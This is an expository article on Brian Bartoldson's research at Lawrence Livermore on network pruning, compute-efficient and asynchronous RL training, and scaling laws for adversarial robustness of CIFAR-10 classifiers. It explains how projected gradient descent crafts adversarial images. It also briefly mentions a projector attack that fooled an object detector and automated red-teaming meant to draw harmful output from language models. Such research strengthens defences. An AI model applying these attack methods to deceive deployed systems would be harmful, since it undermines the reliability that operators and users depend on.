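# Brian Bartoldson's research at Lawrence Livermore on efficient training and adversarial robustness

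## Bartoldson's role at Livermore and the problem of adversarial attacks

Brian R. Bartoldson is a machine-learning researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear-security laboratory in California. He received a PhD from Florida State University in 2020, according to his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Much of his research is on training neural networks with less computation, or on making them withstand inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. A model's adversarial robustness is the share of these inputs that it still handles correctly.

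Bartoldson's research on efficient training and adversarial robustness examines how much accuracy or robustness a given amount of computation yields. His first papers, from 2018 to 2020, were about pruning, which removes parameters from a network, and were followed by a survey of efficient training methods. In 2024 he and three colleagues measured how robustness grows with the computation used in training, and in 2025 he turned to the computation a trained model uses to answer.

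### Why a weapons laboratory studies attacks on AI

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists deterrence, stockpile modernization and fusion research among its researchers' uses of AI. Staff describe many of the laboratory's applications as "high regret", which means that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal, according to the laboratory's page about robust machine learning.

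Bhavya Kailkhura, who leads the laboratory's AI safety team, is Bartoldson's most frequent co-author there. In *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kailkhura gives automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure as examples of high-regret uses. A good test-set score is weak evidence of reliability in such uses, because an attacker can send inputs that look nothing like the test set. Kailkhura illustrated this in a slide talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, with an attack built by the laboratory's "Red AI" team. The team shone a light projector at a scene in front of a camera running Yolo-v5, a widely used object detector. The detector missed a coffee cup or labeled it as scissors, and the attackers needed no access to the detection system.

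Models that generate text raise a different concern, which is that they might reveal information they should withhold. Bartoldson gave Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's newsroom the example of someone seeking sensitive information to build a weapon. Developers may have trained the model to withhold that information, but, he said, "the attack could eventually coax the model to do what it wants."

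The experiments he was being interviewed about involve classifiers of tiny photographs of horses, trucks and frogs, which are some distance from that scenario. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) argue that the small problem is a warning sign, because if nobody has a strong defense for a toy dataset, defending very large models may be impractical or even impossible. The inference is fair, but a strong defense for the toy dataset would prove little about defending a language model that holds weapons data.

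### Colleagues, funding and credit

Kailkhura's team is part of the Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. "Safe and Trustworthy AI", an article in the *CASC Newsletter*, divides the team's work into testing models before release, designing them so that safety properties are provable, and monitoring them in use. The article includes Bartoldson's 2024 paper among the team's contributions. Kailkhura co-wrote eight of the ten papers by Bartoldson that dblp lists from 2021 to mid-2024, counting a preprint and its published version as one. James Diffenderfer, another Livermore researcher, co-wrote four of the ten. The two papers without Kailkhura are about physical simulation, one of them for the design of carbon-capture equipment.

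Most of the money for the robustness work comes from Livermore itself through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the program US national laboratories use to fund research of their own choosing. An early LDRD project in this area was Kailkhura's "Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning" (20-ERD-014). It aimed to prove mathematically that a trained model will hold up under a given range of changes to its input, and to train models so that such proofs succeed. Its outputs include a 2021 paper on compressed networks with Diffenderfer as first author and Bartoldson as second.

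The 2024 robustness study grew out of Project 23-ERD-030, "ForwardProp", which aimed to join neural networks to scientific simulation codes that do not supply gradients, the derivatives that ordinary training relies on. Training without gradients is slow. Wheeler (2026) reports in *FY25 LDRD Project Accomplishments* that the team therefore looked for ways to do part of the training beforehand, with gradients, and considered using adversarial data for that stage. The study's experiments grew to 238 training runs on images of animals and vehicles, but its origin suggests that the laboratory did not set out to fund a large study of image robustness. Two further LDRD projects, 24-ERD-010 and 25-SI-001, supported the 2025 paper on computation done while a model answers.

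In machine learning, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work. By that convention, Bartoldson led the 2020 pruning paper, the survey of efficient training, the 2024 robustness study and the two simulation papers. He also contributed to several projects with larger teams, such as NEFTune (2023), a method of improving language models by adding noise during finetuning, where he is seventh of thirteen authors. He was second author, after Sara Fridovich-Keil, of a 2022 paper on how models perform when the data change.

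The rule doesn't hold for the 2025 paper. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists Bartoldson last of five authors but marks him as an equal contributor with Tavish McDonald and Bo Lei. According to its statement of contributions, Bartoldson led the project, proposed the central hypothesis and the basic design of the experiments to test it, and did most of the writing. He also ran the experiments on the study's one reasoning model, while McDonald and Lei ran most of the other experiments.

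His recent conference work extends well beyond robustness. For NeurIPS in December 2025, Livermore lists him on papers about a reinforcement-learning system for language models, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, and a model that reasons by looping through its own layers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* was a poster at ICLR in April 2026. For the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, Livermore lists him on LongCoT, a benchmark for long chains of reasoning, and on workshop papers about watermarking proprietary datasets, compressing a model's input text, and predicting several words at a time. The lists name only Livermore participants, so they do not show who led each paper.

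### How an attack works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The image classifiers behind the 2024 scaling laws have between 6 million and 316 million of them. During training, a program gives the network examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Inference means running the trained network with its parameters fixed. The computation needed for training or inference is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs.

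An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. In an example Bartoldson gave the newsroom, tiny changes to a picture of a horse make a classifier answer "dog". He attributes this to training, which covers a finite set of images and cannot include every variation of a horse. The model learns to recognize horses well, but there are gaps between the pictures it was trained on, where a slight change in pixels can change its answer.

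The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which Bartoldson's studies use, it is the most that any single pixel value may change. A common choice is 8/255. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 8. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. That is hard to notice in one pixel, but the attacker may change all the values at once, and even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

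Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to choose the shifts. The attack starts from a random change within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's error worse. Each value moves one small step in the harmful direction. If a step carries a value outside the budget, the attack pulls it back to the edge, and the cycle repeats:

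$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)\right)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient, and proj moves δ back into the set 𝒮 of permitted changes when a step takes it outside. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 during training. Suppose a red value of 120 starts at 123 after the random change, and raising it hurts the model at every step. It goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which is over the limit of 128, so it ends at 128. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so researchers call this a "white-box" attack.

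Adversarial training uses PGD to generate new adversarial inputs throughout training and trains the model on them.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss L of the model f without moving any pixel value by more than 8/255. Training then chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the images in the data distribution 𝒟.

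PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a model that survives it may still fall to a better attack. According to Kailkhura's slides, researchers broke almost all heuristic defenses soon after their publication. The field therefore ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For measurements that needed less computation, Bartoldson's team used a 40-step PGD attack, under which accuracy is about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Kailkhura's earlier project sought mathematical proofs of robustness, which would remove the doubt because they cover every attack within the allowed perturbation size, but obtaining them lowers accuracy. Kailkhura reported proofs for only about 32% of test images on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Bartoldson's studies instead measure robustness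 empirically, by attacking the model as hard as is practical and counting the images it still classifies correctly.

Each step of adversarial training in Bartoldson's 2024 setup takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The computation can be counted in forward passes, each a single run of the network from image to answer. An ordinary step takes about three: one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass, which computes the gradients for the parameters. The ten PGD steps in adversarial training take about two each, or 20 in all, because their backward passes compute gradients only for the image and so need about half as much computation. One more forward pass runs on the unaltered image, and the parameter update takes another six because the team's loss function compares the model's output on the clean and attacked versions of each image.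 The total is 27 forward passes per training step.

By 2024, the best classifiers scored close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 71% under AutoAttack. Larger models and more data had helped in earlier work, but nobody had a formula for how much. Bartoldson did not assume that scale would make models safer just because it had made them more accurate. "A larger model may have more vulnerabilities," he told the newsroom, or more computing power might do nothing to fend off attacks.

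## Pruning and cheaper training

A pruned network takes less memory and arithmetic to run. Many networks keep their accuracy after pruning because most have more parameters than they need. More surprisingly, pruning often makes them more accurate. Bartoldson did most of his work on this puzzle as a doctoral student.

By the late 2010s, experiments kept showing that adding parameters improved a network's generalization, its accuracy on inputs it did not train on, even when the network was already big enough to memorize images with random labels. This contradicted the textbook explanation, in which a network with too many parameters memorizes chance patterns in its training data and a smaller one should therefore generalize better. If the extra parameters do no harm, removing them should not improve generalization.

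In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues proposed that pruning helps because each round disrupts the network and the remaining parameters have to adapt. Dropout, a common training technique, has a similar effect because it switches off random parts of a network during training, so that no part can rely too heavily on another. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

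### The generalization-stability tradeoff

To test the idea, the team needed a measure of how much damage a round of pruning does. They used the share of its accuracy that the network loses on the spot:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{t_{\text{pre}} - t_{\text{post}}}{t_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{pre}}$ and $t_{\text{post}}$ are the test accuracy just before and just after pruning. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, instability is (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25 and stability is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Designers of pruning methods usually want high stability, because a method that barely reduces accuracy seems to have picked the right parameters to remove.

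The main experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, two standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, with ten training runs for every setting. The team removed whole filters, which are blocks of parameters that each respond to one visual pattern, from the last four convolutional layers. They removed the filters with the smallest values in some runs, those with the largest in others, and randomly chosen filters in the rest. One schedule removed at most 1% of a layer every four epochs (passes through the training data), and another removed up to 13% or 14% every 40 epochs. Every method removed 42% of VGG11's parameters and 46% of ResNet18's in total, so differences in final accuracy between the methods could not come from the number of parameters removed.

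Less stable pruning gave higher final accuracy, with correlations between stability and final accuracy of −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18, both statistically significant. The correlations strengthened to −0.88 and −0.65 when the team scored filters in ways that spread the pruning methods further apart. Removing the largest filters, which tend to contribute most to the network's output, caused the steepest drops in accuracy, but the networks recovered within a few epochs and ended up with higher accuracy.

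Their lead was small. ResNet18 averaged 87.65% accuracy when it lost its smallest filters in small steps and 88.03% when it lost its largest filters in big ones, a difference of 38 images out of 10,000. Leaving out weight decay and data augmentation, two common techniques that improve generalization, had also made the effect of pruning easier to see. When Bartoldson and colleagues restored both, in three sizes of ResNet, the less stable pruned networks still beat the more stable ones but on average no longer beat an unpruned network. A gentler schedule put the pruned ResNet18 slightly ahead again, at 94.41% against 94.35%.

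The finding is therefore of little use for improving accuracy. It is mainly useful as an explanation, though the correlations are only initial evidence for it. They may also be somewhat fragile. According to the paper's appendix, some of them weakened after a computer received a new graphics driver, and the team had not worked out why.

### Noise or a smaller network?

If pruning helps by shrinking the network, the benefit should disappear when the pruned filters return. The team tested this on VGG11, using the version of pruning that targets the largest filters. At each scheduled round, they held the chosen filters at zero for 50 batches of 128 images, about an eighth of an epoch, and then let them train again.

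Temporarily zeroing the filters led to nearly the same final accuracy as permanently removing them, with similar drops and recoveries during training. Zeroing them for only one batch did not have this effect. When the team deleted the returning filters at the end of training, accuracy fell markedly, so the network had started using them again. Adding random noise to the filters without zeroing them also raised accuracy substantially if it continued for long enough (1,105 batches, or almost three epochs).

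The best evidence in the paper is that pruning still helped when the team changed only the permanence of the removal, making it temporary. This suggests that noise causes the benefit, at least for this network and dataset. It also resolves the original contradiction, because pruning can help for reasons unrelated to having fewer parameters.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that noise during training helps on new images by leading to a "flatter" solution. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which every location is a different setting of the parameters, and training as a descent into a valley. A small change to the parameters barely raises the loss on the floor of a wide valley but raises it a lot in a narrow one. Many researchers suspect that wide valleys are associated with better generalization. The team measured, among other things, how far they could change the trained parameters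 in the most sensitive directions before the loss rose by 0.1. Networks that had gone through less stable pruning tolerated larger changes and were also more accurate.

The flatness evidence is weaker than the zeroing test because it is correlational. Nobody varied flatness while holding instability fixed, so instability might improve accuracy in some other way and lead to a flatter minimum as a side effect. The team also computed flatness on test images, which makes its correlation with test accuracy less surprising.

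More damage does not always help. In VGG11, pruning small or random filters in bigger steps raised accuracy until the steps were so big that all the pruning happened at once. For the largest filters, where stability was already low, bigger steps only lowered accuracy. ResNet18 showed the same turning point when the team raised the total removed from 46% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 87.72% to 87.95% when the smallest filters were removed in big steps, but fell from 88.03% to 87.48% when the largest were removed. The better result in each pair came at an average stability of 98.9%, meaning the network lost about 1% of its accuracy in a typical round of pruning. The 59% settings had only three runs each, so 98.9% is a rough estimate of the stability at which accuracy peaks.

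In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) agreed with Bartoldson that a smaller size cannot fully explain why pruning helps. But they found that explaining the benefit required both the reduction in size and the extra training that pruning schedules usually involve. Extra training cannot account for the differences between Bartoldson's main runs, which all lasted 325 epochs. The two accounts do disagree about the role of size. The zeroing test shows that a network can get the benefit without shrinking, though shrinking may still matter under other pruning methods.

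### Does compression make models less reliable?

A compressed network can be accurate on ordinary test images but less reliable on corrupted ones. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) tested compressed classifiers on images corrupted by blur, fog, noise and similar effects. Conventional pruning tended to make the networks less robust, but "lottery ticket" methods, which look for a small subnetwork that performs well on its own, could match or beat the full-size network. A collection of these compressed networks, with a selector that picks suitable ones for each input, correctly classified 92.75% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Images that an attacker has deliberately altered to cause errors are a much harder test than these corruptions.

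Language models appear to tolerate pruning less well. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which Bartoldson co-authored, compared compression methods on criteria such as fairness, privacy and resistance to adversarial inputs. Removing 50% of the parameters did significant harm. Storing every parameter at lower precision was safer, as long as the reduction was not extreme.

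### A survey of ways to train for less

Pruning a trained network reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the computation needed to train it. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) reviews more than 200 papers on reducing training computation. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the survey in 2023. The three researchers contributed equally. Kailkhura led the design of the classification, Bartoldson led the written review of the literature, and Davis Blalock, of MosaicML, ran the experiments.

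They considered the work urgent because demand for computation was growing much faster than hardware was improving. The largest models of the time used 600,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $1.65 million by one estimate. The survey also cites an extrapolation by Lohn and Musser (2022) in which training the largest AI model of 2026 would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Bartoldson and his co-authors called that infeasible and took it as a sign that the trend had to end.

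The trendline did break, as no AI model of 2026 cost anything close to US GDP to train. The case for cheaper training does not depend on the trendline, because a method that halves the cost of a run is useful whether the run costs thousands of dollars or millions.

The survey sorts methods by the part of training they change (the model, the data or the optimization) and by how they change it. The five kinds of change, called the "5Rs", are to remove something, restrict the values it can take, reorder it, replace it, and retrofit it with an addition. Any of these can save time by making each training step faster or by reducing the number of steps.

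Selective-Backprop, a 2019 method by Jiang and colleagues, shows how the scheme works. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computation in an ordinary training step. Selective-Backprop first computes each image's loss, then mostly skips the backward pass for images that the network already handles well. If it skips half of them, the average computation per image falls by a third. The survey classifies this as "remove", applied to data, because it removes gradients that training would otherwise compute from the images. Jiang and colleagues reported training 3.5 times as fast on small image datasets, with some loss of accuracy.

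Blalock's experiments are a reason for caution about numbers like that. He trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on the ImageNet photo collection with a range of published speedup methods. Training for fewer epochs beat nearly all of them, and Selective-Backprop made training slower with some settings. Training normally shrinks the size of its parameter updates on a schedule, and a short run does well only if it completes a shortened schedule; cutting off a long run partway is far worse. Blalock also did not tune each method to its best, so the results show only that a simple baseline can win.

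Bartoldson and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a speedup compare it with a shorter run and a smaller model, using the same hardware, software and other speedup methods. They also recommend repeating runs and reporting a curve of accuracy against training time, since almost any method can look good at a single point. They caution that FLOP counts can mislead. In one test, splitting ResNet-50's layers into smaller factors cut the number of operations but made the network slower, because moving data in and out of memory was the bottleneck. Removing its normalization layers barely changed the count but saved a lot of time. Bartoldson's later work on compute-optimal adversarial training still counts FLOPs, which makes results comparable across machines but doesn't show how long a given run would take.

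### Training language models without waiting

Training also wastes computing power when hardware sits idle, which often happens when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Standard methods are "on-policy", meaning the answers must come from the current version of the model. Training therefore has to wait for new answers, and the machines that write them have to wait for the next update. Writing answers is slower than training on them because a model produces text one piece at a time but can process a whole answer in a single pass during training.

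*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed generating answers and training the model simultaneously, with training on slightly old answers. Old answers can make the updates worse. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also runs the two jobs simultaneously, but changes the training objective to one that does not require fresh answers.

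In their system, "searcher" machines use slightly outdated copies of the model to generate answers continuously. A "trainer" updates the model using past answers and their scores, which it draws from a store called a replay buffer. Every few updates, the machines pause briefly to add new answers to the buffer and send new parameters to the searchers. When the system runs on four graphics processors (GPUs), three are used for searching and one for training.

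The objective is called trajectory balance. For a question x and an answer y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \left(\log \frac{Z(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y;x)/\beta\big)}\right)^2$$

Here π_θ is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the original model. The reward is r, β controls how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities for each question add up to one. The loss is zero when every answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to that scaling. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the original model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. After training, the first should be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. The second should still have some probability, which helps to keep the model's answers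 varied.

Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote the answer. An old copy of the model will do, since the loss only asks whether the current probability of that text is right. The remaining problem is Z, which would require a sum over every possible answer. The team estimates it from a group of K answers to the same question (20 in the math experiments):

$$\log \hat{Z}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x) + \frac{r(y_j;x)}{\beta}\right)$$

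With this estimate, the loss averaged over the group is the variance of the bracketed quantity, so training pushes the 20 values toward each other.

The team tested the system on grade-school math, on summaries scored for human preference, and on automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that draw harmful output from a model. They report speedups of four times or more. On GSM8K, the math benchmark, a model with about a billion parameters improved from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three runs, after 82 minutes on four GPUs. That is almost 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only earlier method with comparable accuracy. Compared with the fastest baseline, Noukhovitch's asynchronous approach, the system was 1.5 times as fast and 1.8 percentage points more accurate. The summarization task better supports the claim of fourfold speedups, since the system was about five times as fast as asynchronous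 baselines with the same number of GPUs. In red-teaming the speedup was about sevenfold, but the new system had four or eight GPUs and the baseline had one. With eight, it finished sooner but used more GPU time in total.

Training also tolerated old answers only up to a point. In the math runs, the trainer drew 95% of its data from the latest batch of answers, which were at most three updates old, and accuracy fell when the team relaxed this requirement. In one summarization experiment, the trained model's summaries beat the reference 82% of the time when half the data was recent, and 67% of the time when 40% was. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Bartoldson and colleagues extended the tests to models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported high accuracy even as the delay grew.

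*Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) describes another way to get this tolerance. The method keeps a more conventional objective than trajectory balance and suppresses only the most extreme mismatches between the old model and the new one. It matched on-policy training on models of up to 32 billion parameters, even though its data was at least 256 updates old.

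## How far more compute can make image classifiers robust

Bartoldson's 2024 study began with the suspicion that the record on CIFAR-10 stood at only 71% because nobody had yet trained a big enough model on enough data. To check, he and his colleagues used a method from developers of large language models. They adversarially trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit an equation (a scaling law) to the results, and used it to predict what a larger run would achieve. They found that more computation helps, but that matching human vision would take an impractically large amount of it.

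### The training runs

The team trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard image classifier, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used synthetic ones from generators that refine random noise into a picture step by step. Each training set had 5 million to 100 million images, with a maximum of 30 million for three of the weaker generators. Each model saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset meant more new pictures.

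The team measured the quality of the synthetic images by Fréchet inception distance (FID). A separate image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the average and spread of those features differ between the real and synthetic images. An FID of zero means that the averages and spread match exactly. The seven generator settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, with the highest from a generator that stopped after five refinement steps.

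### The scaling law

The main formula has the same form as a well-known 2022 law for language models, with two of its constants adjusted for image quality:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

L is the loss on test images, counting both clean and attacked versions. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger model reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E' is a floor that remains however large both become. Image quality enters through B' and E':

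$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the floor, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 to 0.74 at an FID of 14.26. They also shrink B', because ζ is negative, so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on their best image set and the two quality constants to runs on three other sets. The formula then predicted the losses for two sets they had left out. It failed on the worst set, so they also fitted a more complex formula that could handle all seven sets.

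For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is 6·N·D operations. A forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, and a training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. For image classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues use 7822·N·D, with D counting images. One reason for the larger multiplier is the attack run during training, which raises the compute for a training step to that of 27 forward passes. The other is that an image classifier applies the same filter at many positions in a picture, so each parameter is used in many more operations. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give 77.6 billion operations for one forward pass of a WideResNet with 266 million parameters. That is about 292 operations per parameter,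 and 27 × 292 = 7,884, which is within 1% of Bartoldson's figure.

The team's largest run trained 366 million parameters on 500 million images, some of them repeated. It therefore took 7822 × 366 million × 500 million operations, or about 1.4 × 10²¹. The rule for language models would have given 1.1 × 10¹⁸.

### The 2024 record and the ranking in 2026

The law also shows how to divide a compute budget. With good images, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute calls for roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the images. By this standard, the leading method of 2023, by Wang and colleagues, used too large a model and too few images. Their 267-million-parameter model scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson's team trained a 79-million-parameter model on more images and reached 71.59%.

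That smaller model may be the study's most practical result, since it needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image. It also beat the 71.07% that Peng and colleagues had achieved by modifying Wang's architecture. The 366-million-parameter model reached 73.71%, a new record.

In April 2026 that model was still first on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers. A modified copy of it was second, and the smaller model was third. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes the modification, an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Adding it to Bartoldson's model raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack designed to get around such operations lowered it to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack scores and so names the MeanSparse version as the most robust.

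The ranking leaves out some higher reported scores. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack at a 2025 conference, using a different architecture. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a new final layer that raises the score of Bartoldson's model from 74.1% to 76.4%. The layer's inventors measured both scores with their own attack procedure, so these scores can't be compared with those in the ranking. Even if all these numbers hold up, the record has risen by only a few points since 2024.

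Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bartoldson's best model classifies 93.68% of them correctly, while Bunzel puts the best conventional classifier at 99.5%. Choosing the robust model would mean about six more mistakes per hundred clean images in return for protection against attacks that may never happen.

### A ceiling near 90%

To turn predicted losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line to the results of their own models:

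$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the record model, the law gives 0.059 for the limited model size, 0.075 for the limited data and 0.561 for the floor. The total of 0.695 converts to 73.7%. This prediction is for the PGD attack, where scores are about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so it was slightly low. It was still a good prediction for a run with nearly six times as much compute as any used to fit the law. The record run's training data also included some real images, which may account for part of the difference.

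The floor makes up four-fifths of the predicted loss, so even an infinitely large model trained on infinitely many images of the same quality would reach only about 84% accuracy. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48, and accuracy would level off at about 90%.

Progress toward that level would be very slow. Under the scaling law, using ten times the compute of the record run would add roughly 2.4 percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 700 million times the record run's total, even with unlimited perfect images. By their estimate, that would take 25,000 top-end GPUs 3,000 years.

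The ceiling is much less certain than the slow progress below it. No model in the study got above about 75%, so the line relating loss to accuracy is an extrapolation near 90%. The more elaborate formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same line converts to a ceiling of 87%. An FID of zero is also a poor definition of perfect images, because a generator that copied the real training set would score about zero but give the model no new examples.

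The law also describes only one architecture on one dataset. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Training their larger version five times as long raised its score from 72.17% to 74.97%. Progress was again slow, but other architectures may have different constants and perhaps a different ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing vision transformers on ImageNet's larger photographs.

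Debenedetti and colleagues, whose team included Kailkhura, had reached a similar conclusion about compute in December 2023. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and fitted a simpler law in which accuracy is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.01. Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, taking a model from 60% to 61.4%. The curve has no ceiling, so in principle enough compute would solve the problem, but accuracy grows so slowly that the lack of a ceiling hardly matters.

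Their results are weaker evidence about the limits of scale. Their best model reached 60.14%, and when they repeated an earlier team's recipe, they got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. They used at most 1 million synthetic images and found that compute was more effective with these images than without them. Bartoldson's much larger datasets probably explain some of the difference between the two growth rates.

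Language models may have somewhat better prospects. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did from using it for adversarial training in every model studied, but larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

### When people fail the test too

A ceiling below 100% would be odd if the altered images were still recognizable. To check, Bartoldson's team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that the record model had misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the original images.

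On average, the three people recognized about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified, or 64%. The team assumed that people would also recognize the 7,371 images the network had classified correctly, which gives a human accuracy of (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or 90.46%. GPT-4 recognized 1,160 of the misclassified images, for an accuracy of 85.31% by the same calculation.

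Human performance is close to the ceiling that the law predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to images in which the attack removed or replaced the object, so that no classifier could identify it except by luck. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which means the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of something else.

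The same thing can happen during training. In one example, the weaker PGD attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image was still labeled "horse". Some of the computation in adversarial training may therefore go toward teaching the model wrong answers.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should be required to keep the image valid, because limiting how much each pixel can change does not guarantee that the picture still shows its subject. In the meantime, they propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Of the 9,273 that remain, the record model classifies 7,371 correctly, or 79.49%, and average human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

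The central claim is convincing, but the exact percentages are less so. As the team notes, Gaziv and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to larger photographs can also fool people, especially when the changes are designed to fool a robust network.

All three human judges belonged to the research group and had seen CIFAR-10 before. The team acknowledges that three people are too few and put some of the images in an online quiz so others could check. The judges never looked at the 7,371 images that the network got right. If people misread 2% of those, the overall human score would fall to about 89%.

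People also misclassified some of the original, unattacked images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they scored about 89% on the originals and missed roughly 290 of them. The pictures are tiny, and some are hard to make out even unaltered. Nearly a third of the human errors behind the 90.46% may therefore have nothing to do with the attack.

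The definition of validity is also a problem because it discards images because people misclassified them. The team reasonably wanted to avoid counting lucky guesses as recognition, but this rule was bound to raise the human score on the remaining images. It was also bound to raise the network's score, because the judges examined only images the network had misclassified. The rise from 73.71% to 79.49% is calculated correctly, but on a test set selected in the network's favor.

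The human score and the predicted ceiling are both near 90%, but they measure different things, so their agreement could be partly luck. AutoAttack designed these images to fool one particular network, not people, as the team acknowledges in a footnote. A more robust network would face different images, perhaps with more invalid ones among them.

### Another account of the remaining gap

Invalid images account for at most 727 of the record model's 2,629 failures. In the other 1,902, at least some of the judges could still recognize the object that the network misclassified. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation for failures like these in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

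A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of all images that a network classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, this region extends in about 3,060 dimensions, and most of the images in it look like noise to a person. Because the region extends in almost every dimension, it passes close to every point in the space, so a picture of a dog is always close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

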